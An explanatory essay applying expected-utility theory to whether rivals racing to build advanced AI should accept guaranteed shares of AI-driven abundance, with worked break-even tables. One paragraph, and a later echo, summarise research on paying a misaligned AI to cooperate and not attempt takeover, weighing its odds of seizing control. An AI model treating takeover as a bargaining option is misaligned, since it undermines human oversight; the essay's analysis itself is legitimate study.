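# Guaranteed shares or a gamble on dominance: diminishing marginal utility, risk aversion and AI-enabled abundance

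## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Diminishing marginal utility means that each additional unit of a resource tends to be worth less to its owner than the one before. Several writers on advanced artificial intelligence have used this idea to argue that rivals racing to build it would do better to share the proceeds than to fight over them. Suppose AI multiplies the world's total resources a thousandfold or more. A state or company could try to control everything and risk ending with little or nothing, or it could settle for a secure share of the new total. Even a modest share would far exceed what it owns today, and gaining the rest would add comparatively little that it values. If it tried for everything and failed, it could miss out on nearly everything it stood to gain. A party with such preferences should take the secure share, even if its chance of winning is fairly good.

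Under a settlement, a party receives a guaranteed share, s, of the total after growth, N. If it gambles on dominance instead, it wins control of all of N with probability p and otherwise gets a losing outcome, ℓ. Winning all of N is possible only if someone can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everyone else's resources. Comparing the two options also assumes that a settlement would hold once made. How rivals could trust one another enough for that is a separate problem.

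### Utility, concavity and risk aversion

Early mathematicians of chance valued a gamble at its average payout. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected to this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954). He imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thought that the man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. Because a rule based only on the money can't give both answers, he proposed averaging how much each outcome is worth to the person concerned. In modern terms, a utility function, U, is a numerical scale of how much a party values each level of resources, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

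He also supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so one ducat adds half as much utility for someone with twice the fortune. Adding up these small gains produces a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. The curve is concave, meaning that it keeps rising but less and less steeply.

One of his examples shows how concavity lowers the value of a bet. A player with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on the toss of a fair coin. He will end with either 50 or 150, which average to the 100 he already has. But the loss outweighs the win in utility, because losing halves his fortune, which takes away one full doubling, while winning adds only 0.58 of a doubling. He would value the bet the same as a sure sum of √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gap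 of about 13 ducats between this sum and the average is what the risk costs him. For a player who starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same 50, the gap is only about 6.

A player with a concave utility function is risk-averse, meaning he prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A risk-neutral player has linear utility and cares only about the average, so his certainty equivalent for the bet would be 100 ducats. A risk-seeking player has convex utility, which rises more steeply as wealth grows, and would want more than 100 ducats to give up the bet. Bernoulli mentioned a case where that might be reasonable, that of a prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The second 2,000 would be worth more to him than the first, so he might well stake all he has on a fair toss. Bernoulli set such cases aside as rare exceptions.

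Economists use the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or curvature, γ, to measure how sharply a utility function bends. It is 0 for a straight line and 1 for the logarithm. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however large the resources.

Expected utility theory thus treats risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives an example that shows why some philosophers object. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys each of the first several cups as much as the last, but will not risk a guaranteed minimum without a very large upside. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two, but for different reasons. Either reason could lead a party to prefer a guaranteed share. The two reasons can lead to different choices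 when the quantities are vast, because a thousand cups are worth no more than one to the first person but far more to the second.

Applying the theory also requires a number for p. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, contrasts a roulette player, who knows that a given pocket on a European wheel has a 1 in 37 chance, with someone betting on a football match, who cannot know the chance that the star striker will be injured. An AI race is much more like the football match. A party can still use its own best estimate of p, but its ignorance of the true odds, which decision theorists call ambiguity, may affect its choice in ways that an average does not capture.

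### Drexler's picture in numbers

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied these ideas to AI in a 2018 talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference. He expected AI to automate almost any human task, including the research that produces better AI, and so to enormously expand productive capacity. Drexler (2024) repeated this view in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He coined "Paretotopian" from the economic concept of a Pareto-preferred outcome, which leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

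He begins with two parties who each hold 0.5 of a fixed total of 1, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the total grows to 1.5, both can rise to 0.75, but they still have plenty of reason to fight over the split. If one side takes 90%, the other falls to 0.15, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows to 1,000 and one side again takes 90%, the other still has 100, which is 200 times its starting amount.

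Drexler uses logarithmic utility for illustration, so each outcome can be measured in doublings from the starting point of 0.5. Each table cell shows what a party holds and, in brackets, the number of doublings from that starting point.

| Total after growth | 10% share | 50% share | 90% share | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0.1 (−2.32) | 0.5 (0) | 0.9 (+0.85) | 1 (+1.00) |
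| 1.5 | 0.15 (−1.74) | 0.75 (+0.58) | 1.35 (+1.43) | 1.5 (+1.58) |
| 1,000 | 100 (+7.64) | 500 (+9.97) | 900 (+10.81) | 1,000 (+10.97) |

Large growth also changes which demands count as extreme. If the total rises to 1.5, a party that takes all of the growth ends with 1.0, and its rival keeps its original 0.5. Taking 90% of the total is greedier, since it leaves the rival with only 0.15. If the total rises to 1,000, the order reverses, as Drexler pointed out in the talk. Taking all of the growth leaves the rival with 0.5, or one part in two thousand, while taking 90% of the total leaves it with 100. The two demands are equal at a total of 5, and above that even a 90% share for one side leaves both with more than they have today.

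Drexler writes in the essay that the difference in value between half and 90% becomes "relatively small", which is true in comparison with what a party gains by accepting half. On a logarithmic scale, the step from half to 90% is worth 0.85 of a doubling in every row of the table, however much the total grows. With a total of 1.5, a party that accepts half gains 0.58 of a doubling, so taking 90% would more than double its improvement. With a total of 1,000, accepting half brings nearly ten doublings, and taking 90% adds about a twelfth to that gain. Abundance greatly increases what the party will get anyway and could forfeit by trying to take more.

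This view of the choice depends on the speed of the expansion. Drexler gives 3.5% a year as the usual pace of world growth. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and some 200 years to grow a thousandfold. No government plans across two centuries, so governments bargain over small increments, where one side's gain looks like the other's loss. If AI compressed the whole expansion into a period that decision-makers already plan for, they could weigh all of it in a single choice.

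Drexler then adds that an attempt to take 90%, or everything, provokes resistance that a more moderate aim would not, and that the losses from the resulting conflict could extend to global destruction. He concludes that, given this risk, the expected gain from grabbing is negative. This conclusion is a judgement, because he doesn't estimate how likely conflict is or how much damage it would do.

He also names things that resources alone cannot settle. Some people want to be richer than others, and no increase in the total can give everyone a higher rank. He thinks vast absolute wealth would ease this problem to some degree, since everyone could have a high standard of living even if today's ratios of wealth persisted. He calls the desire for power over other people "problematic" and does not claim that abundance would remove it. He is more confident about security, holding that stable defence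 is possible even between parties with very unequal resources, but he leaves the full case for another occasion. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because a share of 100 is not guaranteed if the side with 900 can build weapons that the side with 100 cannot resist.

### Insurance before the winner is known

A second argument for the same conclusion starts from ignorance of who will win. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) observe that nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. They liken this to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place in it they will occupy. With AI, some of that ignorance is real. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think most actors have fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth,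 which makes them averse to risk in wealth, so an insurance-like scheme that redistributed part of the gains would generally benefit them.

Bernoulli showed why insurance can benefit both sides. A Petersburg merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. His average loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. He should still buy it if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles, because a total loss would hurt him so badly. An insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles gains by selling him the policy at that price. In a contest for control of everything, there is no richer outsider to insure the contestants. They would have to insure one another, each giving up part of its possible winnings in return for a claim on its rivals' winnings.

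They could instead try to protect themselves privately by buying stakes in many competing projects. Bostrom and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Some relevant assets, such as secretive start-ups or shares in certain national economies, are not for sale, and an upheaval large enough to matter might bring widespread violations of contracts and property rights.

They extend the reasoning from wealth to power. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options average one life, so preferring the certain one is risk aversion in the strict sense. They infer that it would be desirable to keep power widely spread, at least enough that individuals retain a decent degree of control over their own lives.

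Bostrom and colleagues present the example as one about typical individuals, and it is persuasive about them. The people who run a leading laboratory or a great power may not be typical, and they may not be very ignorant of their chances either. Bostrom and colleagues themselves accept that advanced AI is more likely to come from some places than others. A party that believes it is well ahead has less reason to insure itself than one that has no idea where it stands, so the case for such a scheme is easiest to make early.

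### A small prize and a costly defeat

Towards the end of his talk, Drexler argued for cooperation on the grounds that those who fight over resources will probably lose, and will not get much if they win. Arguments of this type often conflate the claim that winning everything is only slightly better than having a good share with the claim that losing is much worse than having one.

The table shows how much they can differ. On a logarithmic scale, a party with half of 1,000 gains one doubling by winning the rest, the same as it would gain by going from half to everything today, without growth. Abundance therefore doesn't shrink the prize, but it may greatly increase the loss from defeat. If a defeated party goes back to the 0.5 it started with, it loses nearly ten doublings. If it keeps a tenth of whatever there is, it loses 2.3 doublings, the same as without growth, so the thousandfold expansion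 makes no difference to the choice. With a curvature above 1, growth does shrink the prize. At γ = 2, moving from 500 to 1,000 is worth about one two-thousandth of the improvement from 0.5 to 500, compared with a tenth on the logarithmic scale.

Bernoulli concluded that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however great the possible gain, because in Bernoulli's model utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. He counted a person's ability to earn, even by begging, as part of the fortune, so in his sense only someone who starves has nothing. His conclusion therefore applies to a race that the loser does not survive, and much less to one that leaves the loser poor or subordinate.

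Whether a party gains little by winning everything instead of keeping its guaranteed share depends on its preferences. The gain is not small for a party that values resources in proportion to their amount, since the whole is worth twice as much to it as half at any level of abundance. How bad defeat would be also depends on how the winner would treat the loser, which no utility function can determine. Both factors affect the break-even probability, p*, the chance of winning at which a party is indifferent between the gamble and its guaranteed share, but the rest of the argument depends on which matters more. If parties settle mainly because the gain is small, one that is nearly satisfied with a little will settle even with a lenient rival. If they settle mainly because they fear defeat, a front-runner that promises to be generous in victory weakens everyone else's reason to settle.

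## When a guaranteed share beats a gamble: the calculation

A party choosing between a settlement and a race compares two expected utilities. The settlement is worth U(sN) to it, and the race is worth

p × U(N) + (1 − p) × U(ℓ).

The value of racing rises steadily with p, from U(ℓ) when the party is sure to lose to U(N) when it is sure to win. As long as the guaranteed share is better than losing and worse than having everything, racing and settling are equally good at exactly one value of p. That value is the break-even probability, p*. At p* the two utilities are equal:

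U(sN) = U(ℓ) + p* × [U(N) − U(ℓ)]

Rearranging gives

p* = [U(sN) − U(ℓ)] / [U(N) − U(ℓ)].

The top of the fraction is how much better the guaranteed share is than defeat, and the bottom is how much better victory is than defeat. A party should race only if its chance of winning is above p*.

Because p* is a ratio of utility differences, doubling every utility or adding the same constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. The step from a good share to total control can therefore be called small or large only as a fraction of the whole distance in utility between losing and winning. That fraction equals 1 − p*.

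### Half of everything, on a logarithmic scale

With logarithmic utility, the difference between two outcomes depends only on how many times larger one is than the other. The guaranteed share is sN/ℓ times the losing outcome, and victory is N/ℓ times the losing outcome. Writing R for the stakes ratio N/ℓ, the formula becomes

p* = ln(sR) / ln R = 1 − ln(1/s) / ln R.

Suppose the total is 1,000, the loser keeps 1, and the settlement offers half. Going from 1 to 500 takes 8.97 doublings, and going from 500 to 1,000 takes one more. The break-even probability is 8.97/9.97, or about 0.90, so a party with an 80% chance of winning should settle. The break-even probability falls to 0.67 if the settlement offers a tenth of the total and 0.33 if it offers a hundredth, so the same party should refuse both.

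Under logarithmic utility, the smallest offer a party should accept is its certainty equivalent, N^p × ℓ^(1−p). For a party with an 80% chance of winning, this is 251 units, about a quarter of the total.

### The effect of curvature

Economists often use a family of utility functions in which the curvature γ is the same at every level of wealth. In the notation used here, the formula in the University of Oslo's *CRRA-utility* (2013), a short teaching note, is U(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with the logarithm taking its place when γ = 1. Putting this into the break-even formula gives, for any γ other than 1,

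p* = [(sR)^(1−γ) − 1] / [R^(1−γ) − 1].

The next table gives p* for a party that can take a guaranteed half of everything, or gamble and keep 1 unit if it loses. These and all other unattributed figures in this section were calculated for this report from the formulas.

| Curvature, γ | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
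| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

More growth favours the settlement in every row, but in the first two rows the effect soon levels off. When γ is below 1 and R is very large, the two 1s in the formula hardly matter, and p* settles at s^(1−γ). For a half share, that limit is 0.5 with linear utility, 0.71 with γ = 0.5 and 0.93 with γ = 0.9. A party with γ = 0.5 and a 75% chance of winning will therefore race for everything however rich the world becomes. As growth increases, p* approaches 1 only if γ is at least 1.

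The Oslo note traces the reason to the limits of utility, which has a floor but no ceiling when curvature is below 1, a ceiling but no floor when it is above 1, and neither when utility is logarithmic. For a party with a floor, there is a limit to how bad losing can be, and the values of half and of everything rise in proportion as the total grows. For a party with a ceiling, half of a vast total and all of it are both just under the ceiling, so there is almost no difference between them. With logarithmic utility, going from half to everything is always one doubling, which becomes a smaller part of the utility difference between losing and winning everything as the total grows. That part shrinks slowly, so a thousandfold increase in N, from 1,000 to a million, only raises p* from 0.90 to 0.95.

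### A share is different from a sum

These results are for a share that grows with the total, and they change if the party is offered a fixed sum instead. Suppose a party with logarithmic utility can have 500 units for certain, but would be left with 1 unit if it gambled and lost. If the winner takes 1,000 units, p* is 0.90. It falls to 0.45 if the winner takes a million and to 0.22 if the winner takes a trillion. No fixed sum can keep such a party out of the race once the prize is large enough. But with γ = 2, p* stays at about 0.998 however much the winner takes, because 500 units already bring the party's utility close to its upper limit.

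In *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (2024), the Hebrew University economist Moshe Levy imagines a gamble with a 1% chance of owning roughly all the wealth in the world, $10^15, and a 99% chance of ending up with $1. Someone with γ = 0.5 would turn down a guaranteed $100 billion to take it. The guaranteed sum that matches the gamble falls to about $10 million at γ = 0.75 and $1.41 at γ = 1.

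Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) considered a version of this problem in *Risk-Averse AIs*, where they asked whether people could pay an AI with the wrong goals to cooperate rather than attempt a takeover. They argued that if the AI's utility had no upper limit, then for any payment on offer, some possible prize would be large enough to make it rebel, even if it trusted the offer and thought success unlikely. They therefore recommended training AIs to have utility with an upper limit. Rival states can promise one another a percentage of whatever the total turns out to be, which is much harder to offer an AI. A treaty that promised a fixed quantity of resources would protect against the race only for parties whose curvature is above 1, or if its drafters had guessed the eventual total fairly well.

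### How much growth is enough

The logarithmic formula can be turned around to ask how large the stakes ratio must be before a party with a given chance of winning accepts a given share:

R = (1/s)^(1/(1−p)).

For a half share, this means the number of doublings between the losing and winning outcomes must be at least 1 divided by the chance of losing. A party with a one-in-ten chance of losing needs at least ten doublings, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance needs at least a hundred.

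| Chance of winning | R needed for a half share | R needed for a quarter | R needed for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 256 | 10,000 |
| 0.90 | about 1,000 | about 1 million | 10^10 |
| 0.95 | about 1 million | about 10^12 | 10^20 |
| 0.99 | about 10^30 | about 10^60 | 10^100 |

Halving the chance of losing squares the ratio required. Between evenly matched rivals, a fourfold gap between winning and losing is enough to make a half share as good as a coin toss for everything, so the argument doesn't depend on spectacular technology. For a strong enough favourite, no growth that anyone has proposed is enough. In the talk version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler listed energy on the scale of the solar system, about 10^26 watts, among the things that physics allows. Humanity now uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts. If all resources grew in the same proportion,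 and the loser kept half of today's total, R would be about 10^13, or 43 doublings. A favourite would then settle for half if its chance of winning was below about 98%. A favourite with a 99% chance would need another 57 doublings before it settled.

These very large numbers result from assuming logarithmic utility. With γ = 2, a party with a 90% chance of winning accepts a guaranteed half once R reaches 11, and a party with a 99% chance accepts it once R reaches 101. With γ = 0.5, neither party accepts it at any R. A fairly small disagreement about the curvature of utility therefore matters more than a very large disagreement about growth, at least when one side is well ahead.

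R compares the winner with the loser, so growth raises it only to the extent that the loser falls behind.

### Two great powers

Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* by its researcher Fin Moorhouse in 2026. In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both know this and agree on the odds. Moorhouse gives them logarithmic utility, on the grounds that each cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls.

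With logarithms to base 10, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. If the United States has a chance p of winning, the race is worth 4p to it and 4(1 − p) to China, so the certainty equivalents are 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1−p)) units. At even odds both are 100, so either power would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the race. An even split would give each of them 5,000, fifty times as much.

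The United States prefers half to the race as long as its chance of winning is no more than 92.5%, the break-even formula's result for s = ½ and R = 10,000. The same limit applies to China, so both prefer an even split when the United States' chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. The 10 units that each power has today don't affect this result, but they show how harsh the example is, since the defeated power loses nine-tenths of what it already had.

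Moorhouse measures the value of a deal by its surplus, which is the total minus the two sides' certainty equivalents. A side's certainty equivalent is the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept to give up the race. The last two columns below are Moorhouse's, and the two minimum amounts follow from his formulas.

| US chance of winning | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus | Surplus as % of total |
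|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Moorhouse writes that when the United States has a 99% chance of winning, a deal exists "only barely, and overwhelmingly on the US's terms". He is right about the quantities but understates what the weaker side could gain. Suppose the United States keeps 9,500 units and China receives 500. The United States values its share as much as a 99.4% chance of winning, so it is slightly better off with the deal. China is much better off, because it values 500 units as much as a 67% chance of winning and its actual chance is 1%.

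### The condition for a deal

A division is acceptable to everyone if it gives each party at least its certainty equivalent. Such a division exists if and only if the certainty equivalents add up to no more than N. The further their sum falls below N, the wider the bargaining range, which is the set of divisions that every party prefers to the gamble.

Risk-neutral parties that agree on the odds are a borderline case of this condition. If the loser gets practically nothing, their certainty equivalents are pN and (1 − p)N, which add up to N. The only division neither would reject matches the odds, such as 90% for a party with a 90% chance of winning, and even then both are indifferent between the division and the gamble. Thornley and MacAskill make the same point about a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, which would cooperate only for more than half of it.

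Concave utility makes room for a deal by lowering the smallest guaranteed share each party would accept. With γ = 0.5 and a loser who gets nothing, a party's certainty equivalent is p²N. At even odds, two parties each need a quarter of the total, leaving half as surplus. When one has a 90% chance of winning, they need 81% and 1%, leaving 18%. With γ = 2 and the amounts in Moorhouse's example, a favourite with a 99% chance would accept as little as 99 units out of 10,000, while one with logarithmic utility would need 9,120.

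Moorhouse gives another example, with square-root utility, in which defeat is much milder. One of two parties will get 100 units and the other 25, with even odds as to which. Each values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 56.25 units, while pooling the total and splitting it equally guarantees each 62.5. That 11% improvement is a much weaker reason to pool than the fiftyfold improvement in the case of the two powers, and negotiating or policing an agreement could easily use it up.

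Any two risk-averse parties that agree on the odds can find a division they both accept, provided that the race creates no extra resources. Each would accept less than its average outcome from the race, and the two averages add up to no more than the total available. If fighting would destroy resources, the range of acceptable divisions widens, and even risk-neutral parties can gain from settling. There may be no acceptable division if one party likes the gamble, or if the parties disagree about the odds, since two rivals who are both confident of winning may demand more than the total between them.

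Other things being equal, the range widens further with more contestants. If four powers with logarithmic utility each had a 25% chance at Moorhouse's 10,000 units, each would value the race at only 10 units. Together they would need 40 units to settle, compared with 200 for two powers. But a settlement among four has to satisfy all four, and any one of them can hold out for better terms.

The calculation so far assumes that the guaranteed share is certain to be honoured. If a party thinks its rivals will honour the settlement only with probability q, and would otherwise leave it with ℓ, its break-even probability falls to q × p*. For half of 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, an 80% chance that the deal holds lowers the break-even probability from 0.90 to 0.72. When curvature is above 1 and the total is vast, p* is nearly 1, so the party should settle whenever the deal is more likely to hold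 than the party is to win the race. Thornley and MacAskill reach the same rule for AIs whose utility has a ceiling. In their example, an AI with a 50% chance of a successful takeover prefers a 51% chance of being paid, as long as the payment is worth at least about $394 to it.

### Settling early or waiting

In Moorhouse's table, the surplus is largest at even odds and shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. He argues that both powers should therefore want a deal as soon as possible, even if one is already the favourite.

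If both sides reason well from the same evidence, the expected future value of their estimate of p equals its present value, because if they expected the estimate to rise next year, they would raise it now. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The surplus is a concave function of p, so moving the odds away from even reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards even increases it. The expected surplus therefore falls as news arrives.

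Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. News will soon change this chance to either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. At 65% the surplus would rise to 9,577, and at 95% it would fall to 3,688. The average is about 6,633, so waiting for the news reduces the expected surplus by about 1,776 units.

Moorhouse finds that if the two powers always divide the surplus equally, the favourite, rather than the weaker side, has a reason to wait. In the example, the United States would get 5,789 units by settling today. If it waited, it would get either 5,187 or 8,154, an average of 6,670. China would get 4,211 today, but an average of only 3,330 if it waited.

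China can solve this by offering better terms. Moorhouse argues that the weaker side should give up some of its share of the surplus to compensate the favourite for settling now. If China offered the United States 6,670 units and kept 3,330, each side would be certain to get what it could otherwise only expect on average. Because both are risk-averse, both would prefer this to the gamble.

However, the fall in the surplus overstates the loss from waiting if the powers will eventually settle. They would still have all 10,000 units to divide after the news, but by waiting they lose certainty about the terms. To the United States, the prospect of 5,187 or 8,154 units is worth a guaranteed 6,503, and to China the prospect of 4,813 or 1,846 is worth a guaranteed 2,981. These add up to 9,484, so the two sides lose the equivalent of about 516 units by waiting, less than a third of the drop in the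 expected surplus. The far greater danger is that they wait until one of them has all but won and so has nothing to insure against and no reason to share.

The calculation also counts only information about who will win, but parties may also learn more about what they want. Moorhouse treats this as the main objection to early deals, because people could sign away resources whose uses they do not yet understand. He gives the example of the vouchers for a share of the national wealth that the Russian government gave every citizen in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums. In a reply to Moorhouse's forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties could fix only the general principles of exchange now and trust wiser successors to interpret them. That would preserve some of the benefit of settling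 under uncertainty, but the deal would be a less certain alternative to the race because parties could not tell what they would receive.

### Drexler's footnote

The logarithm creates a difficulty for Drexler, because it makes the step from half to 90% worth the same at every level of wealth. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considers someone who has $100,000 a year for personal consumption. He compares the difference between staying at $100,000 and rising to $200,000 with the difference between rising to $100 million and rising to $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person views it, and that utility functions that ignore this are unreliable across vast differences in wealth.

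If the loser's outcome stays fixed, growth raises p* under logarithmic utility, so Drexler doesn't need to repair his argument by appealing to perspective when the choice is between a share and a gamble. The repair matters for a party that could seek more without risking what it has, because under logarithmic utility that party would still prefer more than half.

Drexler's example is plausible, but a fixed utility function can explain it without perspective. A person with γ = 2 would value the step from $100 million to $200 million a thousandth as much as the step from $100,000 to $200,000. If so, the example is evidence that people's utility flattens faster than the logarithm, and that the last row of the curvature table applies to them. But it is evidence only about personal consumption, and governments and companies want resources for many other purposes.

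Taking Drexler at his word and letting value depend on the viewer's position has a precedent. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that utility depends on how far a person's wealth departs from its customary level, as a talk summary from the Oxford Mathematical Institute explains. Measuring from today's wealth does not by itself make extra wealth matter less. On a logarithmic scale, it subtracts the same constant from the utility of every outcome, which leaves p* unchanged. Markowitz also assumed that utility has an upper bound, and it is this upper bound that would make the second half of a vast total seem unimportant.

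If people judge every gain from their current position, their preferences may also change once they become rich. Two powers that each hold 500 out of 1,000 units would then see the other's half as a chance to double their wealth, which would be as attractive as doubling is today. A settlement that looked obviously right at the start could lose its appeal after it had succeeded. Someone whose utility function is highly curved would not change like this, because a further doubling would still mean little to them.

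Drexler seems aware of the difficulty, since he adds that decision-makers must in effect decide about the whole expansion in a single step. This condition matters a great deal. Suppose two powers each hold half of a total that grows a thousandfold, and the loser of a race is left with its original holding. R is then 2,000, and on the logarithmic scale each should settle for half unless its chance of winning is above 91%. Now suppose the same expansion comes one doubling at a time, each power looks only one step ahead, and the loser of a contest keeps what it had at the start of that step. R is then only 4 at every step and p* is 0.50, so even a slight favourite would race at the first opportunity. Raising the curvature to 2 only raises p* to 0.67.

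At the ordinary pace of growth, the total doubles in about twenty years, so a government that plans two decades ahead is already in the stepwise position. A fast expansion would change this only if leaders saw it coming and treated it as one choice. If each stage surprised them, they could live through a thousandfold increase in resources without ever facing the choice in which a guaranteed half looks like enough.

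## How much the losing outcome weighs

Growth strengthens the case for a settlement only if the loser of the race misses out on it. Suppose instead that the winner always ends up with 90% of whatever there is and the loser with 10%. For a party with logarithmic utility and the offer of a guaranteed half, the break-even probability is then

p* = [ln(0.5N) − ln(0.1N)] / [ln(0.9N) − ln(0.1N)] = ln 5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.73.

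The total, N, cancels out, so a party with a 75% chance of winning should race whether the economy is its current size or a million times larger. The same holds at any constant curvature, because multiplying every outcome by the same factor multiplies all differences in utility by a common factor. The break-even probability is 0.62 at every level of N with γ = 0.5, and 0.90 with γ = 2. The choice therefore depends less on how much richer AI makes the world than on how much of the new wealth would reach a defeated party.

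### What a defeated party might keep

In this example, two powers hold 10 units each today and expect a combined 10,000 after growth. Each can have a guaranteed 5,000. If they race, the loser keeps the amount in the first column and the winner takes the rest. The other columns give p* at three curvatures.

| What the loser keeps | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a hundred times today's holdings) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
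| 100 (ten times today's) | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.990 |
| 10 (the same as today) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 1 (a tenth of today's) | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.9999 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The first row describes a generous hegemon, a winner that controls the world but leaves its defeated rival far richer than before. On the logarithmic scale, a power with an 80% chance of winning should race if its rival would be this generous, but settle if the rival would leave it only 100 units. A promise of generosity has much less effect if the other side only half believes it, because an even chance of keeping 1,000 units or 1 is worth the same as a certain 32 units, which puts p* at about 0.88.

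A loser that keeps what it has today is no poorer, but it lives beside a rival with a thousand times its resources and keeps its 10 units only as long as the rival allows it. The third row is therefore hard to separate from the fourth, in which the winner takes most of what the loser had.

Subjugation is difficult to place in the table because a conquered country could be rich and still have no say in its own affairs. One approach is to ask how many units, held in freedom, the party would consider as good as life under the winner. A government that would give up 1,000 units under foreign rule for one unit of its own should use 1 as its losing outcome. A citizen who cares mainly about living standards might use nearly the full 1,000. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the race and on the curvature of utility, yet have break-even probabilities of 0.92 and 0.73.

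### When losing means death

The last row gives a strange answer because, with a curvature of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Any chance of ending up with nothing then outweighs any possible gain. A party with such preferences should prefer a guaranteed one unit out of a trillion to a 99.9999% chance of the whole trillion. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a road to collect a fortune, since crossing carries a small risk of death. People do accept such risks for ordinary rewards, so these utility functions can't be right about outcomes near zero, even if they describe choices between moderate and large fortunes well.

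If the settlement also carries a small risk of ruin, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the formula cannot rank them. If the losing outcome is very close to zero rather than exactly zero, the formula ranks them almost entirely by which is less likely to end in ruin. A billionth of the total with a 91% chance of survival would rank above the whole total with a 90% chance.

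Giving death a low but finite utility avoids this. Suppose a decision-maker would accept at most a 1% risk of death to double its present holdings. On the logarithmic scale, death must then be 99 doublings below its present position, because a 99% chance of gaining one doubling balances a 1% chance of losing 99. Half of the 10,000 units is about nine doublings above the present position and the whole is about ten, so p* is 108/109, or about 0.991. For a decision-maker who would accept up to a 10% risk of death to double its holdings, p* is about 0.95. Fear of death is a strong reason to settle, but a decision-maker whose chance of winning is above p* could still reasonably race.

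### Disasters that reach the winner

The calculation so far assumes that the winner enjoys its prize safely. But a race to build very powerful AI might also end in a war, or in an AI system that nobody controls, and either could ruin the side that was ahead. If the chance of such a disaster is d, and the disaster is as bad as losing, a party's chance of winning safely is p × (1 − d). It should race only if this is above p*.

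With a stakes ratio of 10,000 and logarithmic utility, p* for a guaranteed half is 0.925. Even a party certain to finish first should therefore settle if the risk of disaster is more than about 7.5%, and a party with a 95% chance of finishing first should settle if it is more than 2.7%. These limits depend heavily on curvature. A certain winner would tolerate a risk of about 30% with γ = 0.5, but only 0.01% with γ = 2. The limits also fall if disaster is worse than defeat. With logarithmic utility, if disaster is as far below defeat in utility as defeat is below victory, the certain winner's limit drops from 7.5% to 3.8%.

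Parties that settle will probably still build advanced AI, so only the extra risk from racing matters. If settling carries a 5% risk of disaster, a party that is sure to win should tolerate a race with a risk of up to about 12%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing imply that the race is very dangerous for whoever wins it. Advocates of racing assume that the first state with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could overpower every other military. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of the system would be disastrous, because no army could stop it. Whoever commanded it would also have overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman describe these dangers as three barriers that a state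 must pass in turn. They don't estimate the risks, but on the logarithmic scale above the risks needn't be large. A 3% risk of failing at each barrier leaves a 91% chance of passing all three, which is below 0.925.

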